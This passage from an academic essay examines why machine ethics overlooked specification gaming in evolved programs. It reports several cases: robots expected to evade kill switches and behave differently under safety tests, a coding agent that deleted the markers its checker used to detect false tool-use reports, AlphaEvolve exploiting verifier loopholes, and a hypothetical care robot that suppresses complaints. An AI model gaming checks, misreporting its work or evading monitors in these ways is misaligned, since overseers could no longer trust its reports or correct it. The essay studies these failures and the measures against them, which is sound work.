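A real case would have been useful for judging Eiben and colleagues' main proposal, which is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. The staff could count the robots, test each new one before release, and stop the whole process with a kill switch. Eiben and colleagues expect robots to evolve ways round such controls. Robots might stop sharing data about their behaviour, or evolve big eyes that make people reluctant to switch them off. The paper does not consider that the safety test would become part of selection, as Ofria's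 test did, and would favour robots that behave differently during the test. The flight recorders it recommends for every robot could help by recording behaviour outside the facility.

They also return to Matthias's responsibility gap. Their remedy requires at least one person who understands how the evolutionary process works and what it means morally. They concede that nobody yet understands it well enough.

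Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Leeds, recommends evolving moral agents with as little human direction as possible. The argument runs as follows:

1. A moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons, and it must be autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous if its actions have their main source in another agent's choices.
3. Present-day machines may be able to respond to moral reasons, but their actions have their source in their designers' choices.
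4. Human actions have their source largely in evolution, which is not an agent.
5. The best hope is therefore to let artificial organisms evolve in a complex simulated world that nobody steers.

The thesis starts from Avida, a platform for digital organisms that Ofria helped build. A designer might generate 10,000 worlds automatically and then pick one at random, because choosing the most promising one could count as steering.

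Such a world has no stated target to game, but the plan also rules out the usual fixes. Anyone who changed the simulator and reran the search to get better-behaved organisms would become the kind of designer Gudmunsen wants to avoid.

The plan therefore depends on free evolution favouring morality. Gudmunsen argues that cooperation will be adaptive in almost any complex world, since it has evolved so often on Earth and game theory supports it. This claim is too strong, because tit-for-tat can never get ahead in a two-round prisoner's dilemma, and free competition in Tierra soon produced parasites. The thesis mentions Tierra only as a platform. It also describes a 2011 experiment by Clune and others, in which Avida organisms that helped their genetic relatives did better than organisms that helped everyone. That is evidence for favouritism towards relatives, which falls short of morality.

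Gudmunsen, however, is unusual in valuing artificial moral agents mainly because a non-human point of view might reveal errors in human theories. A surprising result could therefore be welcome, as the evolved radio was to Layzell. But Gudmunsen also proposes extracting a "moral module" from the organisms and translating real situations into terms it can process. A disposition that evolved under simplified physics might then fail in the real world, which is another instance of the reality gap.

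Other machine ethicists have moved away from evolution. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a Lund University thesis, recommends building moral machines "bottom-up", but uses the term to mean starting from the human practices in which a machine will work. It does not cite the 2018 collection. Reinforcement learning has also become more popular. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik reviewed its use in machine ethics in 2024 and noted that most of this work was only a few years old.

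Reinforcement learning has its own famous examples of specification gaming, and at least one has been cited in machine ethics. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) cites a 2016 OpenAI post about a boat-racing game. The program in that post went round in circles hitting targets and outscored human players by about 20% without finishing the race. A machine ethicist who learns about specification gaming this way doesn't need the older evolutionary cases.

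The table applies the three-part test to the works that deal with evolution or change a design.

| Work | Cites a real exploit? | States the lesson? | Changes a design because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Yes, through the 2018 collection | Yes | Proposes experiments |
| Ecoffet and Lehman | No earlier case, but reports tactical voting in its own experiments | In part: a robot can clean a room in unacceptable ways | Yes, in response to the tactical voting |
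| Eiben and colleagues | No | Yes | Proposes controls and expects robots to evade them |
| Gudmunsen | No | No | No |

### How language models evolve programs

Lehman also helped start the newer technical work. In 2023 he and his colleagues described using a language model to mutate programs, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists this among the forerunners of today's self-improving systems. FunSearch was an early success. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it evolved programs that beat the best known results on a problem in combinatorics. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method to many other subjects.

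*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes the basic loop, which differs from the classical one mainly in how it produces mutations:

1. Researchers supply a starting program and an evaluator, a separate program that runs each candidate and returns a score.
2. The system chooses good programs from its population and shows their code to a language model.
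3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, and the system uses the best candidates as material for later rounds.

The language model does not learn during this process. The improvement comes from selection, as it does in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the evolving program proposes centres for a set of circles. A fixed checker rejects malformed answers and scores the others by the radius it calculates. The program can use any method, from a fixed pattern to random adjustment, because only the radius counts. The mathematician is therefore responsible for ensuring that the score reflects the intended mathematics.

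Random mutation usually breaks a program, so GenProg could find only cheats that took a few crude edits. A language model can write a complete, working function in one step, which makes useful discoveries more likely but also allows more elaborate cheats.

### Cheating in evolved code

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved low-level programs for graphics chips. Sakana reported that these often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Users who tried them soon found errors, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. Outsiders found the fault in this case, whereas Feldt had himself been suspicious of the nearly perfect scores from his aircraft brakes.

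A few months later, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) described a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to write code, and it can modify its own program to create new agents. The system keeps the agents in an archive that grows into a branching tree, so the search can explore several lines at once (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a standard software test, compared with 20% for the starting agent.

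The researchers also asked the system to fix a fault in which agents sometimes reported using a tool, such as one that runs tests, when they had not. To detect this, the researchers added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. Markers in text that the language model had written itself showed that the model was imitating a tool's output.

One agent reduced the false reports somewhat and earned a score of 1.67 without cheating. Another scored highly by removing the imitation markers that the checker looked for, so the checker counted no false reports even though the agent had not solved the problem. This resembles the GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code while the agents modified themselves. Cheating was more frequent when the code was visible, but hiding it did not prevent this case.

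Specification gaming also occurs in mathematics, even though a computer can check many answers exactly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. But some of its solutions exploited loopholes, often in verifiers that checked a condition at finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many.

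A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that a function must never fall below zero between x = 0 and x = 1, and that the verifier checks only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = cos(20πx)

equals 1 at all eleven points, so it passes. Halfway between them it equals −1. A safer verifier would also limit how fast the function can change. If its slope never exceeds L in size and the checked points are h apart, the function cannot fall by more than Lh/2 from the value at the nearest checked point. The verifier should therefore accept it only if every checked value is at least Lh/2. Here L is about 63 and h is 0.1, so the checked values would have to be at least 3.1, and the cosine would fail.

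Other exploits in the study arose because the judges were cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Exact checking thus protects a search from exploits only when the checker tests the full condition.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two similar cases from a search for ways to reduce a language model's memory use. Each evolved program had to decide which stored items to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator did not check that the number of items kept matched the budget, and the search exploited this. The researchers added the check, corrected the affected programs and tested them again. The second exploit used the same gap, but the search did it by changing code that the researchers had marked as off limits. Their open-source tool, OpenEvolve, did not enforce those marks, and its standard instructions to the language model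 did not mention them. The researchers discarded that program, which had appeared at step 1,264, and reported the one from step 1,073.

Such failures are common enough for regular users to expect them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, calls reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. One user said that the system had defined a new kind of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". An evaluator that measures such a list can get whatever length earns the best score. These accounts come from ordinary use of one system, so they are better evidence of frequency than a collection compiled by asking for surprising stories, though they don't give a rate.

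### Countermeasures and their limits

To catch loopholes before a search begins, the AlphaEvolve team collected common patterns that lead to cheating and put them in the instructions for a "critique agent", a language model that reviews each new evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the critique agent was good at finding known kinds of loophole, but new exploits still commonly emerged during the search.

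*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a separate AI agent reads the code of every evolved program that passes the evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs suspected of exploiting the scoring cannot become parents, because a single one with an inflated score could otherwise fill the population with its descendants.

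A small model shows how good the inspector has to be. Suppose that a cheat leaves k times as many offspring as an honest program, that the inspector catches a fraction d of the cheats, and that it wrongly rejects a fraction f of the honest programs. In each generation, the ratio of cheats to honest programs changes by a factor of

k(1 − d) / (1 − f).

With k = 5 and f = 0.05, an inspector must catch at least 81% of cheats to keep the ratio from growing. Catching 90% roughly halves the ratio each time, while catching 70% increases it by more than half.

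The inspector's catch rate may fall over time, because the cheats that survive are those it missed, and their offspring are likely to inherit whatever made them hard to recognize. The inspector has become part of the selection process, like Ofria's test. Researchers would need to check some accepted programs another way to learn whether the inspector still catches cheats.

The problem also affects people who use evolution to make AI safer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, small classifiers that monitor a language model's internal activity. The researchers encountered reward hacking during the search. In the final tests, the evolved probes also improved on the starting design by less than their search scores had indicated, so a team relying on those scores would have overestimated its safety monitor.

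Papers on evolved code that explain specification gaming tend to draw on AI safety research. Zhang and colleagues compare their case with reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues defined it, and the paper on Vesper cites both that work and Amodei and colleagues. These researchers have thus found a theory of specification gaming without drawing on machine ethics.

### Training on the test and training on advice

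Machine ethicists have long wanted to know whether a machine that gives the right answers about ethics will also behave well. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, produced some evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often the models misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas.

Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

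These models were trained rather than evolved, but the first result resembles that of Thompson's circuit, which was reliable only in conditions like those it evolved in. A model can likewise improve on cases that resemble its training and change little elsewhere. This is milder than what Skalse and colleagues call hackable, because the designer is no worse off, but it can still mislead a developer who looks only at the test.

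The result with advice is more encouraging for machine ethics. Yampolskiy and Fox had objected that a machine able to predict moral judgments might not act on them. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, practice in giving moral advice changed how the models acted when they faced a choice themselves. The objection still has some force, because the dilemmas were fictional and a model might act differently when the consequences are real.

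The experiments also suggest that anyone who followed Howard and Muntean's plan to evolve networks on a record of human behaviour would need to test them on different kinds of situations.

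## Explanations for the missing connection

Writers on machine ethics discussed evolving moral agents for more than a decade without using the published exploits as evidence, and most later writers have not used them either. They may not have known about the exploits, they may not have been interested, or the two fields may have sensibly divided the work. Each of the six explanations below makes a prediction that can be checked against the published record.

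| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Researchers passed the evidence on by word of mouth | Outsiders could not find cases, and began to cite them once a collection appeared |
| Researchers treated exploits as bugs or jokes | Cases are in print, but hardly anyone argues from them to a general conclusion |
| Machine ethicists assumed that an agent would carry out the values it received | Texts concentrate on the choice of values, and blame failures on poor values or missing information |
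| Ethicists knew evolution as an explanation of cooperation | Their references on evolution come from game theory and biology |
| Ethicists distrusted forecasts of powerful AI | They set aside arguments about superintelligence but welcome evidence from simple systems |
| The fields had separate venues and training | Few people, meetings or citations connect them |

### Word of mouth, bugs and jokes

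Most stories of evolved exploits circulated inside research groups and at conferences, where Lehman and colleagues say they served "as comic relief during talks", so a philosopher who did not attend those talks would have missed them. But Sims's falling creatures, Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio were all in print by 2002, three years before Allen, Smit and Wallach published their paper on methods for machine ethics. Bostrom later found two of these cases in the evolutionary computation literature, so an interested outsider could find them.

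Still, because the cases spread by word of mouth, people may not have realized how many there were. Someone who came across Thompson's paper would have learned about one odd circuit. To see a pattern, they would also have needed to read papers on computer graphics, electronics and software testing. If that was the obstacle, the 2018 collection should have removed it, but the collection had little effect on machine ethics. The main exception, Ecoffet and colleagues' paper, was written partly by the collection's organizers.

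The way researchers presented the exploits explains more. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers routinely fix the bug, change the experiment and reduce the surprise to a single data point. General warnings existed, but mostly as single sentences in technical papers. Philosophers could cite Axelrod's book for the thesis that cooperation can evolve among selfish players, but no comparable book argued that selection on a score produces whatever earns the score.

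The 2018 collection has "creativity" in its title, so a philosopher who saw only the title might expect a paper about whether machines can be creative. Its abstract recommends the stories to natural scientists who do not realize how lifelike digital organisms can be. In the paper, Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a genie that grants a request literally but in an unexpected way. Muehlhauser and Helm had used a genie to criticize machine ethics six years earlier, but they gave no examples from evolution, which are the best evidence for their argument.

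### The choice of values

Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, a 2009 magazine article, opens with two dilemmas. In one, a computer must decide whether to switch a train onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five. In the other, people are hiding in a cellar from soldiers, and a robot nurse is holding a baby who will not stop crying. The reader has to decide what each machine should do, and can assume that a machine with the right values would do it.

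Other texts have the same emphasis. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a defence of the field, gives its philosophical questions as whether a machine should be ethical and, if so, "which ethics should it embody". In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with two founders of machine ethics, Susan Leigh Anderson holds that all of a machine's actions, however trivial, should fall under its learned ethical principle. This protects against a machine that fails to recognize a moral situation, but not against one whose principle receives the wrong numbers.

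In Wallach's account of bottom-up learning, a robot tries various actions and "is rewarded for morally praiseworthy behavior". Some person or program has to judge which behaviour is praiseworthy, and the robot will learn to do whatever that judge rewards. Wallach does not discuss the judge. He objects to genetic algorithms because they are far from producing faculties as sophisticated as moral judgment. He underestimated evolution, since the exploits show that even a crude search can find ingenious solutions that are not what the designer wanted.

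Some of Allen's remarks count against this explanation. In his 2010 interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that a robot following an instruction must not be "completely opportunistic in the means it takes". He also thought that robots should respond to people's emotions without doing whatever it takes to get a positive reaction. Both remarks closely describe specification gaming. But Allen presented them as requirements for a good robot, and did not add that training on a score could lead a robot to violate them.

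Wallach's article quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared philosophers with people who build robots and wrote of philosophy: "There are no surprises for the creators of the thought experiments". Wallach concluded that computers could test whether ethical theories are practical. Evolved exploits were the kind of surprise Dennett had in mind, but Wallach did not mention any. The assumption that agents carry out their values was therefore common in machine ethics, though not universal. As an explanation for the missing connection, it fits the texts better than an inability to find the evidence.

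### Evolution as a source of cooperation

All five works on evolution in the 2005 paper's reference list concern cooperation or social behaviour. Allen had worked mostly on animal cognition before he took up machine ethics, and in the interview he too discusses social behaviour, explaining how animals build trust by sharing food or grooming each other. He expected some of this knowledge to apply to robot design. Wallach's article likewise gives the evolutionary psychologist the job of explaining innate social tendencies.

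Readers with this background knew that evolution had already produced one kind of moral agent, human beings. They could reasonably worry that repeating the process would take too long or, as Wallach did, that it would produce greed. They had less reason to worry about the scoring rule, because natural selection doesn't use one.

Allen counted genetic algorithms as a way of building moral agents. The drawback he named was that people often cannot tell why a complex system produced a particular outcome. Thompson's circuit is a good example of that problem, but Sims's creatures are not, because anyone who watched them could see that they were falling over.

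This explanation fits the founders of the field but not everyone who followed. Danielson evolved programs himself, and Howard and Muntean cited several specialists in evolutionary computation. All three knew evolution as an engineering method but did not use the exploits.

### Distrust of forecasts

*Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), a post on Allen and Wallach's blog, records that *The New York Times* published an essay by Allen on machine morality on Christmas Day 2011. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen was sceptical about the "technological singularity", a predicted moment when machines suddenly surpass human intelligence, and favoured more modest goals. He argued that designers should make machines better at adjusting their actions to human norms, using technology that already existed or that he expected within five to ten years.

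Allen was firmer in an online discussion of the essay. Replying to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, he called AI enthusiasts "overly optimistic" about what general intelligence would require, and said he had tried hard to avoid science fiction.

The Andersons had a practical reason for similar caution. Michael Anderson recalled in 2021 that when they began, around the turn of the century, most people regarded ethical machines as science fiction. He and Susan Leigh Anderson therefore "purposefully limited the scope" of their research to immediate concerns, hoping to convince sceptics that the subject was real. He did not dismiss superintelligence, and expected that people would have little say in how it treated them if it came when they had given the question little thought.

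This attitude would explain why machine ethicists ignored exploits that reached them through Omohundro or Bostrom, who used the exploits to argue about far more powerful machines. It does not explain why they ignored the original papers. Thompson had presented his circuit 15 years before Allen's essay, so it was relevant even to someone interested only in near-term machines. Philosophy Now, in an editorial for the issue that carried Wallach's article, expected machine morality to be mainly about making autonomous systems safe and their actions consistent with human values, and evolved exploits would have been relevant to that work.

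Distrust of Omohundro's and Bostrom's forecasts cannot explain the omissions in the earliest texts, from 2005 and 2006, because Omohundro published his paper in 2008 and Bostrom his book in 2014. That distrust may have helped the omission to last.

An example of an exploit would have strengthened one argument in Allen's essay. Many of his colleagues thought moral machines were a joke because machines "do only what they are told to do". They held that a robot would rob a bar only if someone had instructed or built it to do so. Allen replied that machines were becoming more independent of direct human control. He could have added that Sims rewarded his creatures for moving fast, and they did so by falling over, which he had never told them to do. A colleague might have correctly answered that the creatures did exactly what the scoring rule specified, but this means that a designer can order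 something harmful without knowing it.

### Separate fields and what citation studies measure

The founders of machine ethics had technical training. Allen had taken postgraduate courses in computer science, specializing in AI, and Michael Anderson is a computer scientist. The two fields' venues also overlapped somewhat, since Wallach and Allen presented work at an Artificial Life conference in 2006.

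Allen thought the difficulty was that engineers and philosophers find different things interesting. In the 2010 interview, he said that engineers like well-defined problems and philosophers like controversial ones. An evolved exploit doesn't interest either group for long, because once someone has found and fixed it, there is nothing left to solve or dispute.

AI developers, in turn, overlooked work in machine ethics. In the Carnegie Council podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen*, Allen and Wallach discuss Delphi, a language model trained on human judgments to give verdicts on moral situations. Users soon found that it condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, but accepted genocide if it saved a certain number of people. Wallach asked some of the better-known people in his field whether Delphi's builders had consulted them, and none had heard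 from the team. Allen complained that the builders had also overlooked hybrid designs, which he had been recommending since 2000.

Several studies have measured how separate such fields are, but only one of those described here covers the years when machine ethics took shape. *Bibliometric Mapping of Computer and Information Ethics* (Heersmink, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2010) analysed the titles and abstracts of 1,038 articles from 2003 to 2009. It mapped 400 selected terms, tending to place two terms close together if they often occurred in the same article. Terms about moral agents and artificial agents formed a relatively isolated group, so discussion of artificial moral agents was somewhat cut off even from the rest of computer ethics. However, the map is based on words rather than citations, and it omits books and evolutionary computation journals.

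The larger studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with topics such as bias and accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started from 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They then built a network of 4,564 authors, linking those who had written papers together and leaving out anyone with only one paper.

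In Roytburg and Miller's network, 83.1% of collaborations joined authors in the same category. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites this result as evidence about citations, but Roytburg and Miller deliberately measured co-authorship instead. Their method also creates some of the separation, because they labelled authors by the papers they had written. Co-authors share at least one paper, so they are likely to get the same label.

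Two of their other measures allow a comparison with chance:

| Measure | Actual network | Same network with labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Both differences are statistically significant but modest. Most of the dependence on a few well-connected people would exist in this network whatever the authors worked on.

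Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring citation. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. They then used a language model to classify whether each paper referred to the other field. By this measure, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers did not. Concerns about tampering with an agent's reward signal appeared almost entirely in the safety papers.

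Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper can get the label just for keeping to its own subject. They also rated a sample themselves, and their ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

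These two studies cover recent papers, not those from before 2011, and neither includes evolutionary computation conferences. They may also contain little machine ethics. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, describes machine ethics as a fairly small area whose position relative to AI ethics and AI alignment is unclear. The figures make it plausible that a machine ethicist today would miss a discussion of specification gaming in the safety literature, but they cannot show why Wallach and Allen did not use Thompson's paper.

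*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), a survey of working systems, shows more directly how the separation continues. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for the word "implementation" with terms such as "machine ethics" and "artificial morality". They left out "Friendly AI" because they considered it theoretical, and they credited the term to Yampolskiy, although Yudkowsky had used it in 2001. A newcomer who learned the field from papers found this way would be unlikely to encounter the evolved exploits or the writers who had cited them.

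### Whether the omission was a mistake

Machine ethicists can reply that they did not need this evidence. On this view, the exploits were engineering faults, and the people who found them repaired them, often with a small change. A philosopher who asks whether a nurse may override a patient's refusal does not have to study how infusion pumps break down. Even if engineers built an optimizer that always did what its designers meant, someone would still have to decide what it should do. The work of Sims and Thompson does not help to settle whether a patient's autonomy matters more than his health.

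The last point is correct, and finding more exploits would not refute it. The point about repair is weaker because the repairs depended on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. Someone had to notice the failure, as Krcah and Feldt did. The failures were also harmless, since a simulated creature that falls over wastes only computer time. A robot that looks after people could injure someone before its designers noticed anything wrong.

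The proposed division of labour also fails when someone turns a moral theory into a score, because the score is a specification like any other. The Andersons' medical adviser scores three duties, which come from a standard list of four principles in medical ethics. They left out the fourth, justice, which is reasonable when the only question is whether to accept one patient's refusal.

Suppose, however, that a hospital used the same duties to plan a robot's rounds, and that each visit earned one point for doing good. Ten visits to one patient would score 10, the same as one visit to each of ten patients. If one patient's room is nearest, the robot can fit in more visits by staying there, so a search for the highest score will find that plan. The program works as written, but the designers' ethical choice about what to count does not suit the new task.

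The defence therefore works for texts that compare ethical theories, but much less well for texts that recommend evolving or training a moral agent, because those agents acquire their values through the score.

### A care robot rewarded for fewer complaints

A hypothetical case can show what machine ethicists might have gained from the exploits. A care home wants a robot that treats residents well. Its designers try many versions of the robot's program and keep those with the fewest recorded complaints. The expected number of recorded complaints in a week is

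R = n × p × q,

where n is the number of things the robot does that residents dislike, p is the chance that a resident complains about one of them, and q is the chance that the complaint enters the record.

With 40 incidents that residents dislike (n), a 0.5 chance that a resident complains about each one (p) and a 0.9 chance that a complaint is recorded (q), the record shows 18 complaints. If better care removes a quarter of the incidents, the number falls to 13.5. If the robot instead makes residents half as likely to complain, or if half of the complaints are lost, it falls to 9. Selection would favour either of these over better care. Even a fall in n may not mean better care, because residents may dislike things that are good for them.

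By about 2010, machine ethicists had proposed several methods that could catch some of this behaviour.

| Way to score well without better care | Method most likely to catch it | How it could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Leave complaints out of the record | A written rule to log every complaint | The robot leaves the room before the resident has finished complaining |
| Respond slowly to residents who complain | Allen's suggestion that a robot reconsider actions that cause anger or sadness | Residents who have given up may look calm |
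| Neglect residents who cannot speak and spend the time on those who can | The Andersons' duties, applied to every choice of whom to visit | Each visit looks good by itself, and the duties do not include fairness |
| Skip unpleasant exercises or medicines | The Andersons' rule for challenging a patient's refusal | The robot supplies the ratings and calls every refusal fully autonomous |
| Flatter residents so that they forgive poor care | A moral Turing test, if the judge notices the flattery | The judge takes it for kindness, and the residents look happy |

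The methods work best when a single action is visibly wrong and someone has thought to forbid or measure it. They work less well when the harm appears only over weeks, or when the check relies on information the robot supplies. Allen's proposal to review actions afterwards in the light of principles could reveal some of the slower harms, but the reviewer would need a source of information other than the complaints record.

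Ethicists could have thought of these dangers without knowing about evolved circuits, since anyone who has worked under a target for complaints could list several. Sims's creatures gamed their specifications without having any motives, but people who know the problem from offices may blame it on dishonest staff and conclude that a machine without selfish motives would be safe.

They also suggest precautions that the methods in the table lack. The designers could keep the complaints record where the robot cannot change it, as Lenat did with part of Eurisko's code. Staff could interview residents chosen at random and look for signs of neglect in those who cannot speak. Ofria's organisms evolved to pass the test that decided which of them survived, so if the care home used its interviews to choose between versions of the robot, it would need a second set of interviews that played no part in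 the choice.
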